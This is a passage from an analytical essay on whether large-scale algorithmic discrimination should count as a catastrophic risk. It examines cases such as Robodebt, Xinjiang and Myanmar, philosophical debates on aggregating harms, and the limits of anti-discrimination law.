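Robodebt supports a wider argument made by the computer scientist Narayanan in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), that focusing on discrimination misses much of the harm done by automated decisions. He begins with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Most of the debate that followed was about this disparity, but Narayanan asks whether the tool would have been just if the error rates had been equal. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they had not committed because of a score they could hardly challenge.

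Narayanan makes a similar point about hiring software that scores applicants on video interviews or online games. Vendors advertise bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. One video tool gave the same applicant a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Software that scored people at random would pass a bias audit, yet applicants would still have to record videos or play games for a meaningless score. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, so poorer people bear most of this burden, a disparity that no fairness measure can detect by examining one system at a time.

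Narayanan gives three reasons why a focus on discrimination so often fails to fix the problem. A statistical disparity may be a symptom of an institution that works badly for everyone. The people affected may have no way to get an explanation or to appeal. And sometimes the dispute is political. For example, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in those neighbourhoods. Narayanan thinks democratic debate, rather than a mathematical definition of fairness, should settle how far a company should correct for past injustice.

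The Dutch scandal is his example of the second problem, but this is only half right because he doesn't mention the use of nationality. A proper appeal would have helped every family that the authority wrongly accused, but it would not have stopped the model from sending too many foreign parents into the process. Robodebt fits his account better. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear path to review, and publishing the algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a body to audit automated decisions, with bias as only one of several things to check.

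If Narayanan is right, a tally of discriminatory harm will understate the damage that automated decisions do. But Robodebt, one of the largest cases, would also no longer count as evidence that discrimination can be catastrophic. Its victims suffered because the government used an unlawful method on them, and they would have suffered just as much if every group had been affected equally.

### The police platform in Xinjiang

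Police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, monitor Uyghurs and other Muslims with a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* is based on an analysis of the mobile app that officers use to connect to it. The platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officers' reports. It alerts police to behaviour that the authorities consider suspicious, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, carrying a phone registered to someone else, or often avoiding the front door. Officers then investigate, and they have sent many of the people they questioned to detention camps.

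In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds, together about two-thirds of those flagged. Widely used estimates put the number of people in the camps at up to a million. There is no reliable count of deaths in custody. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

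China's government denies the abuses and said in late 2019 that everyone in the camps, which it calls training centres, had "graduated". It has not offered compensation comparable to the Dutch or Australian schemes.

The government set out to control people because of their ethnicity and religion, which is plainly discrimination. A learned model may have played little part in it. Many of the alerts that Human Rights Watch found in the app followed simple rules, such as flagging a car when its driver was not the registered owner. The app is only the part that officers carry, and the central system may use more sophisticated methods. Either way, the government had already decided to detain people for ordinary religious and private behaviour, and the platform helped police find them.

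Nobody knows how many people the state would have detained without the platform. Police could have relied on informers and neighbourhood patrols, which they also used in Xinjiang, but they would probably have needed many more officers to watch as many people as closely. The platform may have considerably increased the scale of the persecution without being the reason for it.

### Facebook in Myanmar

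In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that up to 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. Nearly 725,000 people fled to Bangladesh within a year. The mission called for the army's top generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

Facebook was the main source of online information for most people in Myanmar, and anti-Rohingya posts had circulated on it for years. Its ranking algorithms use machine learning to predict which posts a user will react to, and show those first. Hateful posts often provoke strong reactions, so these algorithms can spread them widely without anyone intending it.

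The fact-finding mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred and called the company's response slow and ineffective. But it did not say how much of the violence Facebook had caused. It asked for an independent investigation of that question, and regretted that the company could not provide data on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar.

Amnesty International went further in its 2022 report *The Social Atrocity*, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred and that the company had substantially contributed to the atrocities. Its evidence included leaked company documents. In one from 2020, staff examined a video of an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had already banned. More than 70% of the video's views came from automatic suggestions to people who had been watching something else.

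This is good evidence that the algorithm could spread such material to people who hadn't looked for it, but weaker evidence about 2017, because it concerns one video three years later. It also can't show what would have happened if Facebook had listed posts chronologically. The army planned and carried out the attacks, and it ran propaganda on Facebook through accounts that hid their origin. Hostility to the Rohingya, and laws that denied most of them citizenship, predated Facebook by decades.

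Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its service to incite violence in Myanmar, and it banned the accounts of the army's commander-in-chief and others. Rohingya refugee groups later asked the company to pay for a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh. According to Amnesty, it refused, saying that it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

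### Whether atrocities count as algorithmic discrimination

If Xinjiang and Myanmar count as cases of algorithmic discrimination, then it has already contributed to mass detention and possibly genocide. Otherwise, the worst clear case among the five is the Dutch scandal.

There is a reasonable argument for including Xinjiang. If an employer who trains software to reject women is using an algorithm to discriminate, so is a state that uses software to pick out Uyghurs for detention in camps. However, the remedies for biased software would hardly help there. If an auditor found that the police platform flagged Uyghurs more often than Han Chinese, the police would already know. More accurate data would make things worse by helping the police find more of the people they wanted to detain. The platform is best understood as a tool for carrying out discrimination that was caused mainly by state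 policy.

Myanmar is a weaker example. Facebook's algorithms selected which posts people saw, but they did not evaluate the Rohingya as a lender's model evaluates borrowers. People who used the internet could still kill Rohingya villagers who had never been online. A broad definition of discrimination could cover this, since a protected group suffered worse outcomes that an automated system may have helped to cause. But incitement describes the harm better, and the most relevant precautions are moderating posts and changing how the platform ranks them, not testing for unequal treatment.

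Both cases show that automated systems can make persecution easier, which is a reason to control the sale of surveillance tools and to monitor recommendation systems in countries at risk of mass violence. But they provide little evidence about how much harm an ordinary biased hiring or lending model could do in a country where courts, journalists and opposition parties can still stop it.

### The five cases against the definitions

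The table compares the cases with the definitions of catastrophe given earlier. It includes all the harm in each case, even harm the algorithm may not have caused, which biases the comparison toward counting the cases as catastrophes.

| Case | Global catastrophe | SB 53 | OpenAI's severe harm | Societal-scale harm | Four criteria of systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health care algorithm | Fails on known harm | Fails | Unknown, as nobody has estimated deaths | Probably passes | Passes on scale; the rest is unmeasured |
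| Dutch benefits scandal | Fails | Fails | Fails | Arguable | Probably passes |
| Robodebt | Fails | Fails | Fails | Arguable | Passes on scale and irreversibility; the rest is arguable |
| Xinjiang | Fails | Fails | Depends on whether mass detention is "grave injury" | Passes | Probably passes |
| Myanmar | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |

None of the cases comes close to a global catastrophe as Bostrom and Ćirković define it. The deaths in Myanmar are around the level they considered too small to count, and a thousandth of the level they considered clearly sufficient. The €11.6 billion set aside in the Netherlands is roughly a thousandth of the $10 trillion in economic losses they also considered sufficient. These comparisons will strike many people as callous, and they reflect how demanding the definition is more than how bad the events were.

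The five cases don't meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because none involved a frontier model. If the statute had no such limit and the number of deaths were the only test, the Myanmar case would exceed the threshold of 50 many times over.

Whether the harm in Myanmar meets OpenAI's definition depends on how much of it one attributes to Facebook's ranking algorithm. If "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000, the algorithm would have to be responsible for a fifth of 10,000 killings, leaving injuries aside. Nobody has produced evidence for a share that large, or evidence that rules it out. A share of just over half a percent would be enough to exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths. The dispute over cause therefore matters far more here than uncertainty about the death toll.

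Critch and Russell set no numerical threshold for societal-scale harm, so it is hard to say whether the Dutch and Australian cases qualify. The 43,753 recognised parents are about 0.2% of the Dutch population, while the people who received unlawful Robodebts are just under 2% of Australia's. Hacker and colleagues' criteria suit the Dutch case better because they include damage to institutions and groups. The whole Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021, and debts from one benefit can affect a family's housing, work and health for years.

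The two cases that best fit the definition of algorithmic discrimination, the health care algorithm and the Dutch scandal, count as catastrophic only under definitions without a numerical threshold. Such discrimination might still be able to do more damage, since the harm from the health care algorithm has not been measured and similar tools were in use across the United States. But arguing from the historical record that a biased model has already caused a catastrophe requires using one of the broader definitions or counting harm that came mostly from state policy.

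### No comparable case yet from a general-purpose model

There is no documented case of a general-purpose AI model causing discrimination on the scale of the Dutch scandal. All five cases involved specialised systems, at least one of which was simple arithmetic. The evidence of bias in language models comes mostly from experiments with invented applicants, and the large study of real hiring decisions examined one vendor's game-based tests.

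An incident involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, may come closest. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, though the number of victims may differ from the number of images. The incident shows how quickly a general-purpose product can harm members of one group on a very large scale. But it was mainly abuse by people using a powerful tool, since users asked for the images, and it did not involve unequal decisions about work, credit or benefits.

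The lack of a comparable case is only weak evidence that general-purpose models are safe in this respect, because such harm can take years to document. The Dutch tax authority had used its model for about seven years when the data protection authority published its findings. Obermeyer and colleagues published their study four years after their hospital data ended. In both cases one organisation held the records that revealed the problem. If thousands of employers and lenders each build a product on the same language model, the evidence will be scattered among them.

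Robodebt may also be a poor guide to what more advanced systems would do. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports the Royal Commission's warning that government programmes with more sophisticated AI could have "even more disastrous effects", because it is harder to understand how and why complex systems go wrong. This forecast could be wrong, since a capable model that could read payslips might have detected that a person had earned nothing while on benefits. But officials might have ignored it, as they kept Robodebt going for years after tribunals told them the method was wrong.

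## Whether many lesser harms can add up to a catastrophe

In the documented cases, the clearest examples of a model discriminating caused far less known harm than the numerical definitions of catastrophe require. But many systems may each do some of the damage, so someone who wants discrimination included can look at the total. Their argument would run as follows:

1. Discrimination by deployed models can harm a very large number of people.
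2. It is legitimate to add those harms together.
3. The total, or the lasting subordination of a whole group, can be as bad as an accepted catastrophe.
4. Therefore, governments and developers should class large-scale discrimination with the accepted catastrophes.

### Harm compared with what?

The evidence from hiring, health care and public benefits supports the first premise. But a count of everyone a model treated unfairly can overstate the harm the model added, because human decision-makers discriminate too. In the hypothetical case of 500 firms with the same hiring software, each firm selected 200 men and 140 women from equal numbers of male and female applicants, for a total gap of 30,000. The software reduced the number of women selected by 5,000 if managers would otherwise have selected 150 women at each firm, but increased it by 10,000 if they would have selected only 120.

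Some disparity may also remain whether a person or an algorithm decides. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of every 100 in another. A court's risk tool flags 80% of future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It wrongly flags ten of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend (20%), but only four of the 80 in the second (5%). No imperfect predictor can equalise all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. As Thomsen points out, this is a mathematical fact, so replacing the tool with a judge would not avoid it.

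Thomsen judges whether discrimination gives an institution a reason not to use a system by comparing the system with the alternatives actually available. He doesn't think that bad discrimination is always such a reason, because the alternative might be judges who discriminate more. Requiring a system only to be fairer than humans is too lenient, since a court could then replace a good system with a worse one that was still fairer than its most prejudiced judges. Comparing a system with the least discriminatory one that anybody could train is not enough either, because that system may not exist yet, and in some settings a human might be fairer than any system.

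This standard can be stricter than a comparison with humans. If the vendor in the hiring case already offered a version that selected 180 women, women would lose 20,000 places at firms that kept the old version, even if those firms' own managers would have selected fewer women than it did.

Measured against a human baseline, the total includes only the harm an algorithm adds beyond what human decision-makers would have caused, and for some systems that number will be negative. This doesn't refute the first premise, and it isn't a stricter test for discrimination than for other harms, since SB 53 also counts only harm to which a model materially contributed. If software only continues discrimination that prejudiced managers would have practiced anyway, the discrimination might still be a catastrophe, but not one caused by AI.

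### Headaches and a life

Moral philosophers disagree about the second premise. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross 1997) defends full aggregation, the view that harms can be added without limit. Norcross imagines a vast number of people with mild headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. He argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, must accept that ending enough headaches would justify the killing.

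His argument proceeds in small steps. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than a still larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. If every step is right and "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then one death is better than some enormous number of headaches.

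Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny a step in the chain or give up transitivity. Denying the step at death, the most tempting one to deny, implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Against giving up transitivity, Norcross describes the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

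The chain may not reach death, however. Even if enough cases of any harm short of death outweigh some slightly worse harm, the steps up could keep shrinking, as in the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, which rises forever without reaching 1. In that case, no finite number of steps would connect headaches to death.

Norcross also argues that most people already accept a similar trade-off. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the US would save many lives but make travel less convenient, and few people think the government is obliged to impose one. He thinks it makes no difference that nobody can tell which victims a lower limit would have saved. He imagines a disaster that leaves a handful of survivors in New York. It would be wrong for a governor to have them listed by name and killed, and also wrong to drop a hydrogen bomb on the city so that nobody could ever find out who they were.

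If Norcross is right, the second premise holds for every discriminatory harm, however slight. Supporters of inclusion don't need such a strong claim, because a ruined career is much closer to death than a headache is. The speed limit is an imperfect comparison, since most people who risk dying on a fast road also benefit from driving on it. A minority that a lending model rejects may bear the losses while other people get the loans, and a single total doesn't show how the losses are distributed.

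### One injured man and a World Cup match

A well-known example used against adding up lesser harms comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998; quoted in Bertram 2006, *Philosophers and the World Cup*). Equipment has fallen on Jones in a television station's transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. The station is broadcasting a World Cup match to many viewers, with an hour left to play, and rescuers would have to stop the broadcast for 15 minutes to free him. His injury will not get worse if they wait.

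Scanlon thinks Jones should be freed at once, however many people are watching the football. He compares complaints one person at a time. Jones faces an hour of agony if he has to wait, and each viewer would miss 15 minutes of football if he doesn't, so another million viewers would not add anyone with a stronger complaint than his.

Bertram doubts that most people share this intuition. But full aggregation has consequences that are harder to accept. The philosopher Hart points out that it would favour a large enough crowd even if each person in it faced only a fleeting itch.

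Refusing ever to add up harms to different people would defeat the argument for counting large-scale algorithmic discrimination as a catastrophe, but it would also undermine the case for counting more familiar examples, such as pandemics. A pandemic that kills ten million people is no worse for any one victim than an illness that kills only that person. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) describes the same difficulty in choices between saving one life and saving several. Theories that consider people one at a time can explain why many headaches don't outweigh a death, but they cannot easily explain why numbers matter when lives are at stake on both sides. Scanlon proposed that the extra people break a tie between equal claims, but Zhang reports that this has not persuaded critics.

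Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, calls the philosophical dispute a stalemate after 50 years, with each side claiming that only its own theory treats people as equals. Muñoz argues that equality alone supports neither side.

Some of the disagreement is about which actions are right rather than how bad outcomes are. Norcross notes that a person could think the world would be better without the headaches and still think it wrong to kill someone to end them. A list of catastrophic risks describes severity, but it also directs money and attention, so objections like Scanlon's still apply when discrimination competes with deadlier risks for the same resources.

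### Adding only harms that are close enough

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a middle position known as limited aggregation. Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", fits both judgements because it allows weaker claims to add up against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength.

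In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) decides whether a lesser harm is close enough to death by asking what a person could permissibly do with their own resources. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their resources to save themselves instead of a dying stranger. On this view, a health service should therefore prevent a large enough number of cases of paraplegia before it saves one life. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches never count against a life. Voorhoeve treats a lost arm like paraplegia in *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*.

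An online survey that Voorhoeve cites asked 532 people whether enough cases of paraplegia, or enough headaches, could outweigh a life. About 64% thought that paraplegia could but headaches never could. About 31% thought that neither could, and only 4% thought that both could, as full aggregation holds. Most respondents were philosophy students or members of a philosophy mailing list, so the results are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

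Even philosophers who accept limited aggregation disagree about how severe a harm must be before many cases of it can outweigh a death. Frances Kamm holds that 10,000 cases of paraplegia could not outweigh one death, a view that Voorhoeve calls absurd as guidance for a public health service. Since most discriminatory harms are less severe than paraplegia, Kamm's stricter threshold would prevent nearly all of them from being weighed against deaths.

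### A lost job, a lost child and a wrongful detention

Voorhoeve designed his test for illnesses that nobody caused, but it gives plausible results for the losses that biased systems can help to cause.

| Loss to one person | Relevant to a death? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 in extra interest | Probably not | Most people should give up this much if it would certainly save a life |
| A job, with another found in a month | Probably not | The loss is short and mostly financial |
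| Ten years without work | Probably | It changes the course of a life |
| A night in a police cell | No | It is frightening but soon over |
| Several years of wrongful detention | Yes | Nobody has to give up years of freedom to save a stranger |
| A child whom the authorities take away for good | Yes | A parent may keep their child even if a stranger dies |

How long a loss lasts often matters more than its type. Evidence about how long people stay out of work after a biased rejection would therefore strengthen the argument more than another count of rejections.

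In the earlier invented case, banks refused loans to two million good borrowers, who lost $3,000 each. If a government valued each life at $10 million, the $6 billion total would be equivalent to 600 deaths under full aggregation. Under limited aggregation, these losses probably would not outweigh even one death.

Limited aggregation also helps the argument for inclusion. Voorhoeve gives a stronger claim to people who would otherwise be worse off, so a lost job counts for more if the applicant was already poor, whereas a total in dollars tends to count it for less. The result also depends on the competing harm. SB 53 counts more than $1 billion in property damage or loss as catastrophic, and a year's lost wages are clearly relevant to someone else's lost property. A person who accepts limited aggregation could therefore rank large-scale discrimination alongside a costly cyberattack but well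 below a deadly pandemic.

Critics see this dependence on the competing harm as a flaw. The philosopher Horton raises a related objection about combining separate choices. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that when two groups each lose to another group, merging the two losers and merging the two winners can reverse the result, but argues that this is not devastating for the view. Where a regulator ranked discrimination could then depend on whether it compared risks one at a time or in bundles. Limited aggregation still has defenders, including Mann (2026), who develops Voorhoeve's version under the name "the Relevance View".

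### How many people it would take

Even if it is legitimate to add lesser harms together, the total may be too small to support the third premise. Suppose that ten years without work is one-twentieth as bad as an early death. Then 200 million such cases would equal ten million deaths, which Bostrom and Ćirković considered clearly a global catastrophe, while only 1,000 would equal 50 deaths, the number a single incident must exceed under SB 53.

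If a refused loan is a thousandth as bad as a death, it would take 50,000 refusals to equal 50 deaths and ten billion, more than the number of people alive, to equal ten million deaths. This rate is invented, and there is no agreed way to choose the right one. But the third premise is fairly easy to defend if the harms are compared with the smallest accepted catastrophes, and very hard to defend if they are compared with the largest.

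### Harm to a group as a group

The third premise also mentions the subordination of a whole group, which may be worse than its members' separate losses suggest. Thomsen gives the example of a rule that makes a minority sit at the back of the bus. Even if the back seats are as good as the front ones, the rule can harm the minority by reinforcing false stereotypes, deepening social divisions and undermining self-respect.

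One way to understand this is that the rule also harms people who don't ride the bus. Stigma affects members of the minority who always walk, just as a biased hiring model might discourage people who never apply. On this account the harm is still a sum, but over more people. A more ambitious claim is that the group itself loses something, such as political influence or an equal place in public life, that no member could have had alone. Voorhoeve's test would miss such a loss, because it is based only on what is at stake for each person.

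Unlike the bus rule, which was public and humiliating, a hiring score is usually secret, and rejected applicants may never learn that others in their group also did badly. The software could still reinforce stereotypes if it left one group visibly absent from good jobs, but that would have to happen over time and across many employers.

Subordination can be a catastrophe without mass death. Many people would describe apartheid in South Africa that way regardless of how many people it killed. But apartheid enforced subordination through laws, police and the denial of the vote over decades. The example does not show that biased software could produce anything close to it in a country whose laws forbid discrimination.

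### Damage that builds up slowly

Another argument for including discrimination is that it could help cause a later disaster. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) challenges the usual picture of this risk, which involves one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum" from his definition of catastrophe.

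Kasirzadeh proposes that existential risk can also be accumulative. Smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until an event that society would otherwise have survived causes permanent collapse. Climate change is similar, since each emission has almost no effect on its own.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

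Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Greater connection makes a global crisis more likely, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, and the world did recover from the worst of the pandemic. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh answers that a realistic model has to be complex, and recommends running simulations and looking for early warning signs.

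Discrimination has only a small part in the scenario, as unfair profiling within a wider system of surveillance. A cyberattack starts the collapse, and the story would end in much the same way without the profiling. The comparison with climate change is also weaker for discrimination, because emissions mix in one atmosphere where scientists can measure the total. Unfair decisions might build up as poverty or distrust, but researchers would have to show how much they contribute and at what level a society becomes fragile, a threshold Kasirzadeh does not set.

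The accumulative hypothesis therefore gives governments a reason to monitor discrimination as a possible contributor to disaster, but it doesn't show that discrimination is itself a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh also recommends different precautions for the two kinds of risk, with central control over superintelligence development and a network of bodies to watch for accumulating damage in each sector. The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction to argue that a model of how humanity might survive AI must cover more ways a threat could arise.

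### Disadvantage that outlasts the software

Discrimination might also count as a catastrophe because it is hard to undo. If a model keeps one generation out of good jobs, their children grow up with less money and fewer contacts. The children's poorer results may then become training data for the next model, so the disadvantage could last long after the first model's vendor has closed.

Suppose a biased system lowers a group's income by 20%, and half of any income gap normally disappears in each generation. After three generations, the gap is 2.5%. If later systems learn from the unequal records and only a fifth of the gap disappears each generation, the gap is still about 10% after three generations. The group's total loss over all future generations is then two and a half times what it would be if the gap halved each generation.

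That is a large increase, but the gap still closes. The gap would be permanent only if none of it disappeared, and a society that noticed this could change its laws, schools or software. Entrenchment therefore adds to the total harm but doesn't make discrimination irreversible in the way extinction is. Entrenchment is more dangerous where a government wants the gap to last, or where those who gain from the gap can block reform.

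The people directly affected, however, never get the lost years back, even if their grandchildren do well. Deaths in an earthquake are irreversible in the same sense, even if the city recovers.

### Joy Buolamwini on slow deaths

The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini argues that AI already threatens lives. Her study *Gender Shades* found that commercial facial analysis products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She calls people whom AI systems harm "the excoded". In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she applies the term to Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, who were all falsely arrested because of AI.

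In *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, an interview with Strickland, Buolamwini said the "x-risk" that worries her is the risk of being excoded. Her examples include autonomous weapons and AI systems that kill people slowly by limiting their access to health care, housing and economic opportunity. *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, connects this slow harm to structural violence, the sociologist Johan Galtung's term for the harm done when institutions prevent people from meeting their basic needs.

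"X-risk" normally means a threat to humanity as a whole, but Buolamwini uses it to mean a threat to the existence of particular people. Her claim would be false in the usual sense, since nobody expects biased housing software to end the species. It is much stronger as a claim about priorities. If discrimination kills people, those who want to count it as a catastrophic risk no longer have to explain how lost jobs could add up to outweigh deaths, because discrimination would also be causing deaths.

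Suppose a model wrongly denies extra care to ten million patients, raising each patient's chance of dying by one in 10,000. About 1,000 more of them would die, though no doctor could say which deaths the model caused. Norcross's argument about unidentified victims applies here too, and gives no reason to count these deaths for less.

But nobody has shown that these deaths happened, even for the well-studied US health care algorithm. To do so, researchers would need to compare patients whom the model passed over with similar patients who got the care, and subtract the deaths that would have occurred if doctors had chosen the patients themselves. Buolamwini has identified a plausible way for discrimination to kill on a large scale, but has not shown how many people it has killed.

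### Recovering from unfairness

A common reply to all these arguments is that a society can recover from unfairness but not from extinction. Kasirzadeh notes that writers on AI usually separate existential from social risks by how far the harm spreads and whether society can recover. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made a similar distinction in 2023 when CNN asked him about the researcher Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns. He said they were different from his own and not "existentially serious".

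The reply is a good reason not to call ordinary algorithmic discrimination an existential risk, but not a reason to exclude it from the wider class of catastrophic risks, because most events accepted as catastrophes are recoverable too. A country can recover from a $1 billion cyberattack, and the world has recovered from pandemics that killed millions.

Adding up harms, as supporters of inclusion do, also gives more weight to extinction risk. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. If losing ten years of work counts as one-twentieth of a death, which is an invented rate, that equals 160 million people each losing ten years of work. Someone who accepts full aggregation in order to count discrimination must also count these expected deaths, and discrimination may then rank far below extinction.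 However, the probability of extinction is disputed, and biased systems are already in use.

### Whether the label should follow severity

The argument for inclusion also has to assume that equally severe harms belong in the same category. This is doubtful, because they may need different precautions. A laboratory can test before release whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. But showing that a hiring model has kept part of a minority out of work for ten years requires employment records, and much of the harm has happened by the time those records exist.

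If every widespread harm is called catastrophic, the label can't help an official who has money for only one project decide which harm to address.

Kasirzadeh worries that when separate groups of experts deal with social, catastrophic and existential risks, they can all miss harms that build up across those categories. Shared monitoring would address much of this problem even if the categories stayed separate.

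Supporters of inclusion could also make a narrower claim by reserving the label for discrimination that deprives a large part of a group of work, care or liberty for years, and that is much worse than what the available alternatives would have caused. This would leave out most biased products, including many unlawful ones. It would also fit with limited aggregation, since each person's loss would be serious, and it would give researchers something definite to look for.

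## Whether anti-discrimination law already contains the harm

Someone who accepts that lesser harms can add up may still deny that large-scale discrimination is a catastrophic risk. A biased hiring or lending model mostly causes lost pay or extra interest. Anti-discrimination law already makes somebody liable for these losses, and a court can order a defendant to compensate the victims. When lawsuits begin or a regulator steps in, the vendor has to repair or withdraw the model, and the harm stops growing. On this view, exceptional precautions against discrimination would only duplicate ordinary law. They suit a danger like an engineered pandemic, which might kill the people who would have sued and which no defendant could pay for.

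Each step of the argument that the law limits the harm depends on how well the law works in practice. The best available test is *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit about software that handles hundreds of millions of job applications a year. After almost four years, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### What a claimant has to prove

In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes protect people with disabilities and people aged 40 or over. A claim of disparate impact does not require proof of intent. For such a claim based on age, the claimant must show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue, and show that it caused the disparity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*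 (2025).

Under Title VII, the employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. In age cases, the employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show.

Suppose hiring software rewards an unbroken work record and selects 200 of 500 men but only 140 of 500 women. To challenge her rejection, a woman would first have to learn that software had scored her. She would then need the selection rates for both sexes, which only the firm has, and enough information about the model to connect the gap to career breaks. The firm could reply that the job requires recent practice, and she could propose a short skills test instead. She might well win, but she is unlikely to find out that she has a case.

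The EU's equality directives, which member states must write into national law, put less of the burden of proof on the claimant. Someone who alleges indirect discrimination must establish facts from which a court may presume it. The employer must then disprove it or show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that employees could not tell what determined their wages. The court held that once women showed that they earned less than men on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could help people whom an opaque model rejects.

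Claimants would still need to know how a model treats different groups on average. A German firm twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer, without interviewing her. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to find out whom the firm had hired, although the firm's refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Data protection law gives Europeans some right to an explanation of an automated decision, but an explanation of one decision doesn't reveal how a model treats a group.

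The directives also have gaps. They prohibit racial discrimination in employment, housing and services, but prohibit discrimination based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only in employment. A lending model that penalised older borrowers would fall outside them, though national law might prohibit it.

### Where the law has worked

Enforcement can succeed when the discrimination is crude. In 2020 the tutoring company iTutorGroup set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by sending two applications that differed only in date of birth and getting an interview only with the later date. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued, and the company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 people.

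A lawsuit can also lead a vendor to change its product. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, settled a suit in 2024 over its effect on Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers. It paid about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring many voucher holders. Fear of such suits probably has a wider effect than the suits themselves. Pymetrics, the vendor in the large hiring study, tried to remove bias from every model it built, and US employment law gave it an obvious reason to do so.

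These cases are good evidence for the bounded-harm argument, but the iTutorGroup applicant could expose the rule by changing a single input. Applicants have no equally simple test when a learned model gives them a lower score because of a combination of postcode, college and career gaps.

Winning may not bring full compensation either. Under Title VII, a disparate-impact claimant can get lost pay and an order against the practice, but damages for distress and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination. Working out who lost pay is also hard. In the hypothetical case, the firm rejected 360 women, 60 of whom would have got interviews if women had succeeded at the same rate as men. To identify the 60, someone would have to rerun the software without the faulty criterion, and then guess how many of them would have got the job.

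### Suing the company that made the software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. By his account, he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used its screening tools, and every one had turned him down. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records his claim that one of these jobs closely matched his existing contract work for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggested to him that no human had read the application.

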